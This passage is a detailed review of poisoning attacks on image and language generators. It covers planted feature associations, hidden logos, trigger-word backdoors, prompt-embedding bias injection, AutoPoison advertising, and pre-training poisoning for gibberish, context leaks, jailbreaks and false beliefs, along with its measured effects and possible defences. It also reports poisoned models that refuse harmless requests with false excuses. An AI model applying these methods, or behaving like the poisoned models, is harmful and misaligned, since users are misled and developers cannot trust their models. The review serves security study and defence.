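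All six changes are statistically significant and in the intended direction. If the generated faces had the same marginals as the training photographs, men would make up about 35 per cent of faces with high cheekbones in the clean Diffusion-GAN models and 66 per cent in the poisoned ones. In DDPM-IP, the share would rise from 39 to 51 per cent. These percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the changes, because the generated marginals were different.

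The result for olive oil and eggs is much weaker than the others. The MCC changed by only 0.026, and the mutual information fell from 0.010 to 0.007, as expected when a negative association moves toward zero. The classifiers for these two ingredients were also the least accurate of the eight. DDPM-IP couldn't learn Recipe1M because its training was unstable. The evidence from food pictures therefore comes from one generator.

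### Why the association comes out weaker

Mohus and colleagues report that the generated association is often weaker than the one in the poisoned training set. They think this is partly because the generators learn to produce convincing pictures but not to match the training statistics exactly, especially for rare combinations of features. The clean models support this explanation, because they weaken genuine associations too. High cheekbones and maleness have an MCC of about −0.24 in the original photographs, but −0.135 in pictures from clean Diffusion-GAN models and −0.063 in those from clean DDPM-IP models.

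Classifier mistakes also account for some of the loss. A wrong label in the measurement has the same effect as a random label flip in the training data. At an error rate of *h*, a probability's distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2*h*. As an invented example, suppose the classifier gets 15 per cent of the cheekbone labels and 3 per cent of the male labels wrong, and the errors are independent. The measured association is then about 0.7 × 0.94, or 66 per cent, of the real one. Such errors affect only the measurement, so the generated pictures would be more biased than the table suggests.

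If Diffusion-GAN weakened the association between high cheekbones and maleness in the main experiments, its training set must have had an MCC above 0.44. Reaching that value takes an ε of at least 0.167, which means replacing at least a third of the training photographs. The kept-out photographs could not have supplied that many suitable faces without repeats. So unless the generators strengthened the association, the researchers either used photographs more than once or had another source.

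In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the attack with smaller shares of the data. Using the open-mouth and lipstick pair and Diffusion-GAN, they gave the attacker control of 0 to 30 per cent of the dataset, in steps of five percentage points, and trained ten models at each step. The association grew fairly steadily with the attacker's share. The difference from the clean models was not significant at 5 per cent (*p* = 0.16, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the attack had no effect), but it was significant at 10 per cent (*p* = 0.038) and clear at 20 per cent (*p* = 0.002).

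An attacker who controls 10 per cent of a dataset may change less than 10 per cent of it. Given the shares for cheekbones and maleness, pushing the association as far as possible within that tenth means replacing 5.8 per cent of all the photographs, which raises the MCC of the whole training set by about 0.12. Ten models per step may also be too few to show whether 5 per cent had a small effect.

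### Mixed results for colours

For features on a scale, the researchers tried to raise or lower the correlations between the average red, green and blue values of CelebA photographs. They tested all six combinations of colour pair and direction on Diffusion-GAN, and only lowering the correlation between red and green had a significant effect. The colours were already strongly correlated, presumably because a bright picture tends to have a lot of all three, so there was little room to raise the correlations further.

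They then tried the three most promising attacks on DDPM-IP. Both attempts to lower a correlation worked. The third attack, meant to raise the correlation between green and blue, significantly lowered it instead. It also raised the average amount of both colours, which it was supposed to preserve.

This may be because the theorem covers exact swaps, while the experiment used approximate ones. Nobody can simply exchange the average greenness of two photographs, so the researchers looked for the real photograph closest to the one an exact swap would produce. Because the match is inexact, each replacement can shift the averages slightly, and small shifts in the same direction add up over thousands of replacements.

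### How well the attack stays hidden

Mohus and colleagues place associative poisoning at level 2 of their stealth ranking because it preserves the number of samples and the marginals of the two target features, but their proof covers only those two features. Replacing one person with another also changes the other features in the photograph. Suppose that women with high cheekbones wear lipstick more often than women without them. The attack on cheekbones and maleness removes women with high cheekbones and adds the same number without them, so fewer photographs show lipstick. A level-1 detector, which checks the frequency of each labelled feature, could then detect the change. The attacker can avoid this by matching the replacements on other labels, as in the version for several features, but suitable photographs then run out even sooner.

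The researchers also tested whether the attack is detectable in the finished models. They counted it as hidden if clean and poisoned models did not differ significantly in the two marginals or in picture quality. None of the marginals differed significantly in the six comparisons, and the paper concludes that the attack barely affects them. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The share of generated faces with high cheekbones, which the paper lists for ten clean and ten poisoned Diffusion-GAN models, ranges from 0.058 to 0.506. With so much variation, comparing the two groups would miss a real shift of ten percentage points more often than not.

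In both generators, the poisoned models also tended to generate fewer faces with high cheekbones than the clean ones, although the difference could easily be due to chance in Diffusion-GAN (*p* = 0.31) and might be in DDPM-IP (*p* = 0.14).

Some of this variation is not caused by poisoning. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained generators on unaltered CelebA data and compared how often each feature appeared in real and generated faces. For clear-cut features such as maleness, the average gap was as small as 0.71 percentage points. For features that are matters of degree, it was never below 3.25 points, because many faces lie close to the classifier's decision boundary and a slight change in the images moves many of them across it. Three of the four facial features in the attack (high cheekbones, a slightly open mouth and lipstick)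 are matters of degree, so their marginals are hard to measure reliably.

This unreliability helps an attacker avoid detection. The 20 models in the cheekbone experiment gave high cheekbones to 22 per cent of faces on average, compared with 45 per cent in the training photographs. A developer who noticed such a gap would have no particular reason to suspect poisoning, because clean models also fail to match the training proportions.

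The researchers measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares features that an image-recognition network extracts from two sets of pictures. A lower score means the sets are more alike. They compared each model's output with its own training set. In Diffusion-GAN, the poisoned models had significantly higher scores than the clean ones for both pairs of facial features (*p* < 0.001 for cheekbones and maleness, *p* = 0.038 for mouth and lipstick). For vanilla and baking soda, the poisoned models had significantly lower scores. The other three comparisons showed no significant difference. By the paper's own criterion, the attack stayed hidden in only three of six cases, although the text describes the scores as nearly identical.

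Mohus and colleagues reply that a real victim would have no clean models to compare with. A developer who trains one model on poisoned data gets one FID score, and a slightly raised score looks like ordinary variation between training runs. This is a good answer for that developer, and the differences in the paper's graphs are small. But a developer who kept a copy of the dataset from before the attack could compare the joint probabilities directly, or train a model on each copy.

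Zhang and colleagues found that feature frequencies could drift while quality scores held steady or improved, and that a generative adversarial network had considerably larger shifts than a diffusion model of nearly the same quality. A developer who picks the version of a model with the best FID score therefore may not get the one most faithful to the data, and has not checked for a planted association.

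### Tables and text

Mohus and colleagues tested only images and left text, sound and tables to future work. Tables matter because organisations use generative models to produce synthetic records in place of sensitive ones, such as patient files. If an attacker plants a link between a diagnosis and a gender, any model trained on the synthetic records can learn that link.

In the closest experiment on tables, the attacker changes the language model's prompt rather than its training data. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, asked language models to produce new rows of a table after reading up to 100 example rows, some of them supplied by the attacker. The attack becomes data poisoning when somebody trains a classifier on the synthetic table.

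In one test, the researchers varied the share of women with high incomes in the example rows and kept the men's share at one half. They told the model to generate equal numbers of women and men. In the generated rows, the share of women with high incomes rose roughly in line with the examples, while the men's share stayed near one half. The link was stronger with 80 examples than with 20. The overall share of high incomes also rises, so this isn't strictly associative poisoning, and a check of the income column alone could reveal it. To keep the overall share fixed, the attacker would have to lower the men's share by the same amount.

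Recasens and colleagues also tested a deliberate attacker, who gives the biased rows ordinary values in the other columns, such as standard working hours. They report that classifiers trained on the resulting tables treated the targeted group less fairly but still performed well overall. The biased prompts were detectable in principle. In all eight cases the researchers checked, the gap between groups in the prompt fell outside the range covering 95 per cent of clean prompts, though sometimes only narrowly. As with the image generators, this check requires clean data for comparison.

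In another test, the researchers planted a pattern that would be harder to find than a link between two features. They raised the rate of high incomes among Black women and white men in the examples, and lowered it among white women and Black men. If the changes balance, high incomes remain as common as before among women and among Black people, so comparing income with gender or race alone finds nothing. Finding the pattern requires comparing all three columns together, which would put it at level 3 if the ranking by Mohus and colleagues went that far. Granite-8B, a small language model, reproduced the pattern, and did so more strongly when given more examples. The balance was imperfect because the rates for the two favoured groups rose steadily while those for the other two fell or levelled off, so comparing pairs of columns might still have revealed a trace.

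## Putting unrequested content into generated images

Associative poisoning rearranges features already in the training pictures. An attacker can also add a new feature, such as a company's logo, so that the model draws it for users who didn't request it. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang et al., CVPR 2025) does this without a trigger.

The attack builds on the observation that an image generator will draw an object the prompt doesn't mention if that object recurs in its training pictures but never in their captions. A generator learns which words go with which objects from many captioned pictures. It can connect a backpack to the word "backpack" because the two tend to occur together. A logo that appears in pictures of dogs, kitchens and skiers has no word of its own, so the model learns it as something that pictures in general contain and becomes more likely to draw it for every prompt.

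### Hiding a logo in a training picture

Jang and colleagues wrote a program that places the logo where it could plausibly belong, such as on a mug or a shirt. Pasting the logo onto each picture at random would be simpler, but reviewers easily notice pasted logos, and a model trained on such pictures draws the logo prominently, like a watermark. The program works in three stages.

The first stage teaches an image generator to draw the logo. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open model, on pictures of the logo in various settings, with 20 to 30 pictures for each logo they had invented. They also included pictures from the target dataset so that the model could imitate its style.

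The second stage finds a place for the logo in each picture. The program adds a little noise to the picture, then has the fine-tuned model remove it using a prompt for the logo. After a few rounds, the logo tends to appear on a surface that suits it. The rest of the picture changes too, so the program uses this version mainly to find the location. An object detector picks out anything that looks like a logo, and a second model compares each candidate with the real logo.

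In the third stage, the program pastes the logo it has just detected into the original picture and redraws only that region, repeating this until the detector recognises the logo. It then zooms in to correct small details.

The program fails on some pictures, such as snowfields and other smooth scenes, where the logo either stands out or doesn't appear at all. According to the supplement to *Silent Branding Attack*, the researchers left out pictures on which the program repeatedly failed and favoured visually complex ones, where a small logo is easier to hide. An attacker who has to poison a particular dataset may have to work with pictures that are less suitable.

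### Why the attacker leaves the captions alone

If the captions mentioned the logo, the model would learn to draw it mainly for prompts that mention it. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) reports an experiment with 125 pictures of Pepsi. The researchers captioned the pictures with a model and changed "pepsi cola" to "cola" in every caption. They duplicated these pairs to make 500, added them to about 100,000 ordinary pairs and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the mixture. Clearly recognisable Pepsi logos appeared in 3.4 per cent of the generated pictures after four epochs (passes through the data), 29.0 per cent after six and 54.8 per cent after ten. Because the captions left out the brand name, the model learned to associate the brand with the ordinary word "cola". The captions in a silent branding attack have no such word in common, so the logo becomes associated with the whole dataset.

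Leaving the captions alone also helps the pictures pass automatic filters. People who build datasets often discard badly matched pairs using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Adding the logo changed this score by only about 0.01 on average, and an attacker can choose pictures whose scores are already high. Someone who reads the captions will not find an error either, because "A dog on a beach" is still a true caption if the dog has a small logo on its collar.

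### How often the logo appears

Jang and colleagues poisoned two datasets. One had 3,000 pictures made with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and represented the large collections that developers use to improve a model. The other had the 78 cards of a tarot deck and represented the small sets that people use to teach a model an artistic style. They fine-tuned SDXL on each dataset, generated 100 pictures from new prompts that didn't mention a logo, and counted the logos with their detector. The table gives averages over eight invented logos.

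| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney set: outputs with the logo | Tarot set: outputs with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| **50%** | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| **100%** | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The logo appeared in generated pictures at 40 to 57 per cent of its rate in the training data. Even when every training picture had the logo, fewer than half of the generated pictures did. Longer training might narrow this gap, since the Pepsi logo was still becoming much more common between the sixth and tenth epochs.

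The detector also makes mistakes. When the researchers showed people some of the pictures in which it had found a logo, people agreed with the detector in 85 per cent of cases. At that rate, the 45.0 per cent in the table would fall to about 38 per cent. But the researchers did not check pictures in which the detector had found nothing, and it can miss highly stylised logos, so the true figure could also be higher.

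The poison hardly affected performance on the task the model was fine-tuned for. On the Midjourney set, the score for how well pictures matched their prompts was 0.313, compared with 0.314 for a model trained on the original pictures. On the tarot set, the style similarity score fell from 0.880 to 0.872. A developer who relied on these scores would have no reason to suspect an attack.

The same poisoned pictures can affect different models, because the program doesn't tailor its edits to any one of them. When all the training pictures had the logo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew it in 27.6 per cent of outputs for the Midjourney set and 44.9 per cent for the tarot set. FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture, drew it in 23.9 and 33.9 per cent. Jang and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank the models by vulnerability, because the models also differ in resolution.

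The logo can also spread to models whose training data the attacker did not tamper with, because people post generated pictures online and other developers may collect them for training. The researchers fine-tuned new models on pictures from poisoned ones. In three of the four trials, the logo rate fell only moderately, from 51 to 43 per cent, from 48 to 41 and from 43 to 35. In the fourth, it fell from 18 to 7 per cent. A developer who mixed the poisoned pictures with many clean ones would probably see a larger drop.

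### The price of doing without a trigger

Jang and colleagues also tested two versions of the attack that activate only on certain prompts. In the first, they added the phrase "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned pictures. In the second, they left the captions unchanged and put the logo only on pictures of backpacks. Both versions used the Midjourney set, and the rates are for prompts that contain the phrase or ask for a backpack.

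| Share of training pictures poisoned | Prompts with "4K, high quality" | Prompts for a backpack |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| **5%** | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| **10%** | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| **25%** | 65.0% | 78.5% |

With 5 per cent of the pictures poisoned (150 in a set of 3,000), both versions produced the logo slightly more often than the trigger-free attack did with all of them poisoned. The logo also first appeared at least as early in training, after an average of 9.5 epochs with the phrase and 6 with the backpacks, compared with 10.4 for the trigger-free attack.

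This twentyfold difference arises because the triggered attacks concentrate the poison. If few clean captions contain the trigger phrase, most of the training pictures captioned with it show the logo, so the model learns to associate the two. In the trigger-free attack, nothing in the captions distinguishes poisoned pictures from clean ones, so at best the model learns how common the logo is overall. The Pepsi experiment also concentrated its poison, because the altered pairs made up only about 0.5 per cent of the training data but probably a large share of the pairs about cola.

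However, the rates in the two tables aren't directly comparable, because the triggered rates cover only prompts that contain the phrase. Suppose a quarter of the training images are poisoned and the triggered model never draws the logo without the phrase. The two attacks then put the logo in the same number of generated images if about one prompt in six contains the phrase (10.5/65.0 = 0.16). If the phrase is rarer, the trigger-free attack produces more logos.

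"4K, high quality" works like a semantic trigger, because many users type such phrases out of habit. The backpack version is a topic-activated attack.

### Judging pictures singly and together

The researchers tested whether people would notice the poison in the training data. They warned participants that an attacker might have manipulated some of the pictures. They then showed each participant 25 poisoned pictures mixed with 25 originals, one at a time, and asked whether each picture was suitable for training. Participants reported manipulation in only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of pictures, with similar rates for poisoned and original ones. All the poisoned pictures in a batch had the same logo, so most participants saw it 25 times without identifying it as a sign of tampering.

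GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can interpret images, did little better when it judged the pictures one at a time. It rejected about 6 per cent of the poisoned pictures, close to the rate at which it wrongly rejected originals. But when the researchers showed it several pictures together and asked about the whole set, it noticed the repeated logo. After finding the logo in one picture, it consistently found it in later ones.

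Jang and colleagues demonstrated the method on a few examples. They did not measure how often it works on a large dataset, because running GPT-4o on that many images takes a lot of computing power. They also did not measure how often it would flag a harmless repeated pattern.

The method should work best against attacks that need a large share of the pictures to be poisoned. If 25 per cent of the pictures have the logo, 98 per cent of random batches of 20 will contain it at least twice, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of batches if 1 per cent of the pictures have it. A checker using random batches could therefore easily miss the backpack attack, and would do better to group similar pictures first.

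Silent branding is less stealthy than associative poisoning in the ranking by Mohus and colleagues. It is at level 1 because it raises the frequency of one feature while leaving the number of pictures unchanged. Counting how often the logo appears would in principle expose the attack, but people are unlikely to count a logo they have never heard of.

Users might also notice the logo in the finished pictures, since it has to be visible to work as advertising. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) avoid this by hiding a very faint logo in the generated picture, which becomes visible only when the user asks a second model to edit the picture. In a test with the Mercedes-Benz logo, they changed the colour values by only 2 on a scale that runs to 255. The logo appeared in 45 per cent of the results when the user asked the editing model to add a car, but in 4 per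 cent when the user asked for a bag.

Across six logos, the attack succeeded 44.4 per cent of the time when the attacker ran the image service and added the logo directly, and 32.2 per cent when the attacker instead distributed a model fine-tuned to add the logo. The hidden logos are usually in the background, so Sun and colleagues tested a defence that redraws the background before editing. It stopped 87.4 per cent of the attacks through the service and 92.3 per cent of those through the model.

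### Changing the model instead of the data

An attacker can also bias a generator through model poisoning. An earlier attack needed expensive fine-tuning to plant a bias that a combination of trigger words activates. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't retrain the model. It changes the prompt embedding, the list of numbers that a text encoder produces from the user's prompt before the generator starts drawing.

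To make pictures gloomier, for example, the attacker has a language model write 200 neutral captions and then rewrite each one with negative adjectives. If *n*ᵢ is the embedding of a neutral caption and *b*ᵢ is the embedding of its negative version, the average difference is

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ (*b*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ)

Adding *d* to the embedding of any prompt makes the picture more negative. A fixed shift is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others, so Huang and colleagues also trained a small module that adjusts the parts of *d* to suit each prompt. The resulting picture might show a frown, a tense posture or a darker background.

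A vision-language model compared pictures generated with and without the shift. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures, it rated 80.2 per cent of the altered versions more negative than the originals, compared with 14.4 per cent in a control test with unaltered pictures. Adding *d* without the module gave a slightly higher rate, 82.2 per cent, but changed the pictures more.

With SDXL, the same attack on pictures of people gave a less clear result. The share rated more negative rose from 1.7 to 35.1 per cent, but the judging model rated another 33.4 per cent more positive. The judging model was also unreliable, rating the second of two identical SDXL pictures more positive 46.9 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to SDXL's tendency to draw cheerful pictures, but that can't explain why identical pictures were rated differently.

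Huang and colleagues also showed pairs of pictures to 24 people. When asked which picture was more likely to contain a planted bias, participants chose the altered one 35.8 per cent of the time and the original 35.7 per cent, and were unsure the rest of the time. When asked which was more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3 per cent of the time and the original 8.9 per cent. They could therefore see the difference but did not recognise it as tampering. An ordinary user sees only the altered picture and has no original for comparison.

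Two existing methods for reducing bias barely affected the attack, lowering the rate from 80.2 per cent to 78.2 and 79.6 per cent. Inspecting the training data wouldn't help either. But the attacker has to work for the developer, run the service or distribute a doctored copy of the model. Anyone who can inspect the whole system could find the extra module, and removing it would restore normal behaviour. An attacker who runs the service can apply the bias only to users in a certain country, which isn't possible by poisoning training data to bias every prompt.

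A backdoor in the text encoder can affect ordinary prompts without the attacker intending it to. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) studied an encoder trained so that a trigger character in the prompt led to black-and-white pictures. Without the trigger, some prompts that asked for a black-and-white photograph produced colour pictures.

They attribute this to the two aims of the backdoor training, which are to move prompts with the trigger toward the embedding for "black and white" and to keep ordinary prompts where they were. This leaves the target almost unchanged but distorts the embeddings around it, so small differences in wording near the target can cause large shifts.

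Chen and Zhu measured the shift for each prompt as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its embeddings in the clean and backdoored encoders, so a shift of 0 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. They compared 120 prompts related to the target with 120 unrelated ones, none of which contained the trigger. On average, the related prompts shifted 9.43 times as much as the unrelated ones when the target was black and white, 3.17 times as much when it was blur, and only 1.50 times as much when it was a dog. They found a similar pattern in a model poisoned with Nightshade, an attack that corrupts one concept through its training pictures.

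The black-and-white backdoor also reduced the match between prompt and picture significantly more for related prompts than for unrelated ones (*p* < 0.001). For the dog backdoor, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.83). Chen and Zhu suggest that the dog backdoor still caused severe failures on a few prompts, but the evidence is weak. Among the worst-affected 5 per cent, the match fell by at least 0.026 for related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and among the worst 1 per cent it fell slightly more for unrelated prompts.

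The usual tests miss this damage because they average over general captions, few of which concern the target. The amount of damage also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. When the attack trained only the encoder's embedding of a new trigger word, the results for ordinary prompts hardly changed.

The encoder can stay distorted even after the trigger is removed. Existing repair methods cancel the trigger word's effect, but prompts without the trigger still pass through the distorted encoder. Chen and Zhu propose retraining the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts. This is feasible for Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original text encoder is public, but not for a model whose owner has no clean copy.

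## Shifting what a language model believes and recommends

An attacker can bias a language model with text that openly states the preference or falsehood they want it to repeat, whereas the silent branding attack depends on captions that never mention the logo. For example, training on a page that says HP printers are more reliable than Epson printers makes the model slightly more likely to answer "HP" when a user asks which brand is more reliable.

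Suppose a training set contains 300 comparisons of two printers, half of them favouring each. An attacker who adds 700 comparisons in favour of the first printer raises its share from 50 to 85 per cent. A model that learned these proportions would recommend that printer to most people who asked, although 700 short texts are a negligible part of a web-scale dataset. A checker who knows the right answer can identify a planted date or measurement as false, but can't point to an error in a planted opinion.

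Researchers often describe the result as a change in the model's "beliefs". In the studies below, this usually means a change in which of two competing answers the model assigns a higher probability.

### Advertising in fine-tuning data

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced an early version of this attack, called AutoPoison. It targets instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on instructions paired with good responses. The attacker takes an ordinary instruction, adds a request to mention McDonald's, and sends both to another language model. The attacker then pairs that model's response with the original instruction, so the request never appears in the training data.

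The researchers poisoned 1 to 10 per cent of a set of 52,000 examples. They trained models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters and measured the share of responses to new instructions that mentioned the brand. That share rose with the proportion of poisoned examples, and larger models were more susceptible. One poisoned model put McDonald's first in a list of famous Swedish companies.

The attack worked better than inserting "at McDonald's" at random points in existing responses. The paper suggests this is because text from one language model is already fairly predictable to another, so a model can be trained to produce it without changing much else. Scores for fluency and relevance hardly changed. In a second version, the poisoned examples taught models to refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse. For example, one model refused to name the largest American state on the grounds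 that it could not browse the internet.

Other work from 2023 tied the bias to a subject. Wan and colleagues used instruction tuning to associate James Bond or Joe Biden with positive sentiment, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025).

### The first test in pre-training

Outsiders can reach pre-training data more easily than fine-tuning data, but later training might remove whatever an attacker planted. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first test of whether such poisoning survives later training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*.

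They trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 0.1 per cent of the data, or about 100 million tokens, was poison. The attacker knew nothing about the model's design and couldn't choose when in training the poison appeared. The researchers then turned each model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on good answers and applying DPO. These two steps, known as alignment training, were meant to make it helpful and safe.

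The poison consisted of invented conversations between a user and an assistant. The attacker could not know which special markers the developer's chatbot would use to separate the two speakers, so the conversations imitated the formats of five existing models. None of these matched the finished chatbot's format.

The researchers tested four attacks, three of them with a trigger.

| Attack | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Result after alignment training |
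|---|---|---|---|
| **Denial of service** | Yes | Produces gibberish | Persisted, affecting up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| **Context extraction** | Yes | Repeats the text it was given, which may be private | Persisted |
| **Jailbreaking** | Yes | Complies with harmful requests | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| **Belief manipulation** | No | Favours a chosen product or a false answer | Persisted |

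When a prompt lacked the trigger, the model poisoned with the denial-of-service attack answered as fluently as a clean model. The attack still worked when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001 per cent of the data. They ran this experiment only with the denial-of-service attack, because it was the strongest of the four, so the smallest amount of poison that would shift a preference is unknown.

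In the context extraction attack, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under an existing handwritten attack.

The jailbreaking result is weak evidence that alignment training removes backdoors, because the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with so little training may have been unable to learn such a complex behaviour.

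To test belief manipulation, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs for factual comparison, such as two rivers of different lengths. They picked which product to favour at random, but always favoured the wrong answer in the factual pairs. They had GPT-4o write 50 questions for each pair, used 40 in the poisoned conversations, and kept 10 for testing. The test therefore measures whether the bias carries over to new wordings of the same comparison, but not whether a model taught to favour HP over Epson would also favour HP over Canon.

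This is a lot of poison for each comparison. If the attacker divided the 100 million tokens evenly, each pair would get a million tokens and each training question 25,000. At 50 tokens per conversation, each conversation would appear about 500 times in training.

After alignment training, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues plot the increases on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points, so the effect was at most that large. A clean model should favour a randomly picked product about half the time, which leaves room for an increase of about 50 points. The attack therefore achieved at most about half the possible increase for products, even with all that repetition.

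These figures also come from comparing prepared answers, not from text the models wrote. For each test question, the researchers took two answers, one for each side, and recorded which had the higher probability. As in the DPO experiment with negative views of AI, an answer can be more probable than its rival and still be too improbable to appear. The score also ignores the size of a shift. It counts a success if the attacker's answer goes from slightly less probable than its rival to slightly more, but a large increase in an answer that was already ahead doesn't change the score.

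The paper prints a few written answers. Asked whether Texas is larger than California, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter chatbot wrote that Texas was slightly smaller and gave invented areas for both. Texas is actually over 60 per cent larger. This answer shows that the planted falsehood can reach a user, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

Two features of the experiment limit how far the result applies to commercial models. The researchers appear to have trained one model of each size for each attack, so the variation between training runs is unknown. They also used only about 5 per cent of the data available for the full version of their model. Across eight standard tests, their largest model averaged 51 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the fully trained one. Full training would include more genuine text about Texas, but also more poison if the attacker's share of the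 data stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1 per cent of a pre-training dataset. They cite an estimate that well-timed edits could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia just before a developer copies it. Wikipedia makes up 4.3 per cent of the dataset they used, so the attacker could reach nearly 0.3 per cent of the whole. But poisoning 0.1 per cent this way would mean replacing about 2.3 per cent of Wikipedia's text at the right moments and hiding repetitive conversations about printers in encyclopaedia articles. An attacker who used their own websites would avoid this problem but would need developers to collect the pages.

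They also expect the poison to pass most filters, because it is ordinary English without the broken formatting or toxic language that filters detect. They did not test this. Removing near-duplicates, another common step, might catch much of the poison if each conversation appears hundreds of times, unless the attacker rewords the copies.

### False facts in a later update

Developers also update existing models by continuing pre-training on newer text. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested whether false statements in such an update can displace facts a model has already learned.

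They paired well-established answers with plausible wrong ones, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. They presented both versions in many forms, including encyclopaedia entries, news reports, forum posts and multiple-choice questions. The full collection covers 212 items in nearly 148,000 texts, and the experiments used 52 items. The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these texts alone. The false version appeared in 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of the training texts.

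To measure a preference, they compared the probabilities of the right answer *y*⁺ and the wrong answer *y*⁻ to a question *x*:

ΔLL = log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*)

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Marseille" 0.1, ΔLL is ln 6, or about 1.8. A negative value means the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the correct one. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they also sorted the models' written answers into correct, poisoned and ambiguous.

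| False share of the training texts | Answers giving the falsehood |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 5–9% |
| **50%** | 27–33% |
| **90% or 100%** | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Ambiguous answers, which matched neither version, typically made up 25 to 35 per cent of the total at every level of poison. The falsehood mainly replaced correct answers, so the models did not simply become less certain.

*Layer of Truth* claims in its abstract that poisoning 50 to 100 per cent of the texts flips more than 55 per cent of answers, but its results show this only at 90 per cent and above. An earlier version of the abstract claimed that beliefs flip after "minimal poisoned exposure", which fits the later results even less well. When 10 per cent of the texts were poisoned, true statements outnumbered false ones nine to one, and the models mostly kept the right answers. The share of false answers rose roughly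 in proportion to the share of false texts.

Individual preferences often changed abruptly, staying stable for a long time and then switching from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next. When all the texts were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. The paper's settings limit each step to 1,024 tokens, so the shift appeared within about a million tokens.

Churina and colleagues also looked for where in the network the shift toward false answers occurs. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer each layer favours. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the shift was concentrated in the last dozen of its 36 layers. Copying a clean model's internal state into a late layer of the poisoned model restored the right answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases. This helps to locate the change, but it does not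 show that the poisoned model still contains the correct fact, because the copied state comes from the clean model.

The training also affected tasks unrelated to the planted falsehoods. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply at every level of poison. Continued training without poison caused only a modest drop, so the length of training can't explain the result. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on a test of formal logic, but the 3-billion-parameter model did not, and the paper gives no clear explanation for the difference.

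Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, stayed largely stable. A model can therefore learn that Marseille is the capital of France and still do well on the test, because the test asks about other things. However, a developer who ran HellaSwag would have seen the damage from the attack. Late in training, some models also fell into repetitive loops when explaining their answers. A real update would mix the false statements with a lot of ordinary text, which might prevent this damage but would also expose the model to the falsehoods less.

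The researchers trained the models on false statements in English, then asked them the same questions in English and Russian. Correct answers became less common in both languages, but the planted falsehoods carried over less reliably. The models increasingly repeated the falsehoods in English but gave more ambiguous answers in Russian.

At early checkpoints, the models could also generate justifications for the falsehoods. One output gave the atomic number of helium as 4 because its nucleus has four protons (it has two). Churina and colleagues take this as evidence that the training changed the stored fact as well as the final answer. But they included the false answer in their question and asked for the reasoning behind it, so a model might generate a justification just because it follows instructions.

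It is unclear whether larger models are easier to shift. In the AutoPoison experiments they were, and in *Layer of Truth* the highest rate of false answers came from the largest model. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in belief manipulation and call the general question open.

### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their *Nature Medicine* paper. According to NYU Langone Health, corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm. That is a hundredth of the share that Zhang and colleagues used for belief manipulation, but Alber's team looked for harmful medical content, while Zhang's compared the probabilities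 of prepared answers.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. A medical exam covers many subjects, and probably only a few of its questions concern the poisoned ones. If an attack reverses the answers to 5 questions in a test of 1,000, the score falls by at most half a percentage point, which a developer would probably attribute to chance.

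Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. A program can pick out the medical claims in an answer, look for each one in the graph and flag those it doesn't find. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a trade-press report, says the method could catch around nine-tenths of harmful content. The false-alarm rate matters too, because doctors may ignore a checker that flags too many correct statements.

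*Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* presents the graph's independence from the language model as its main advantage. The check needs neither the training data nor any knowledge of what the attacker planted. But it covers only claims recorded in the graph, so a true claim about a new treatment may look false. It also can't detect a planted preference for one printer over another, since there is no database of correct opinions to compare it with.

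Babatunde Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. The amount of reliable medical text varies between datasets, so the same share of poisoned text might have a larger or smaller effect in another dataset.

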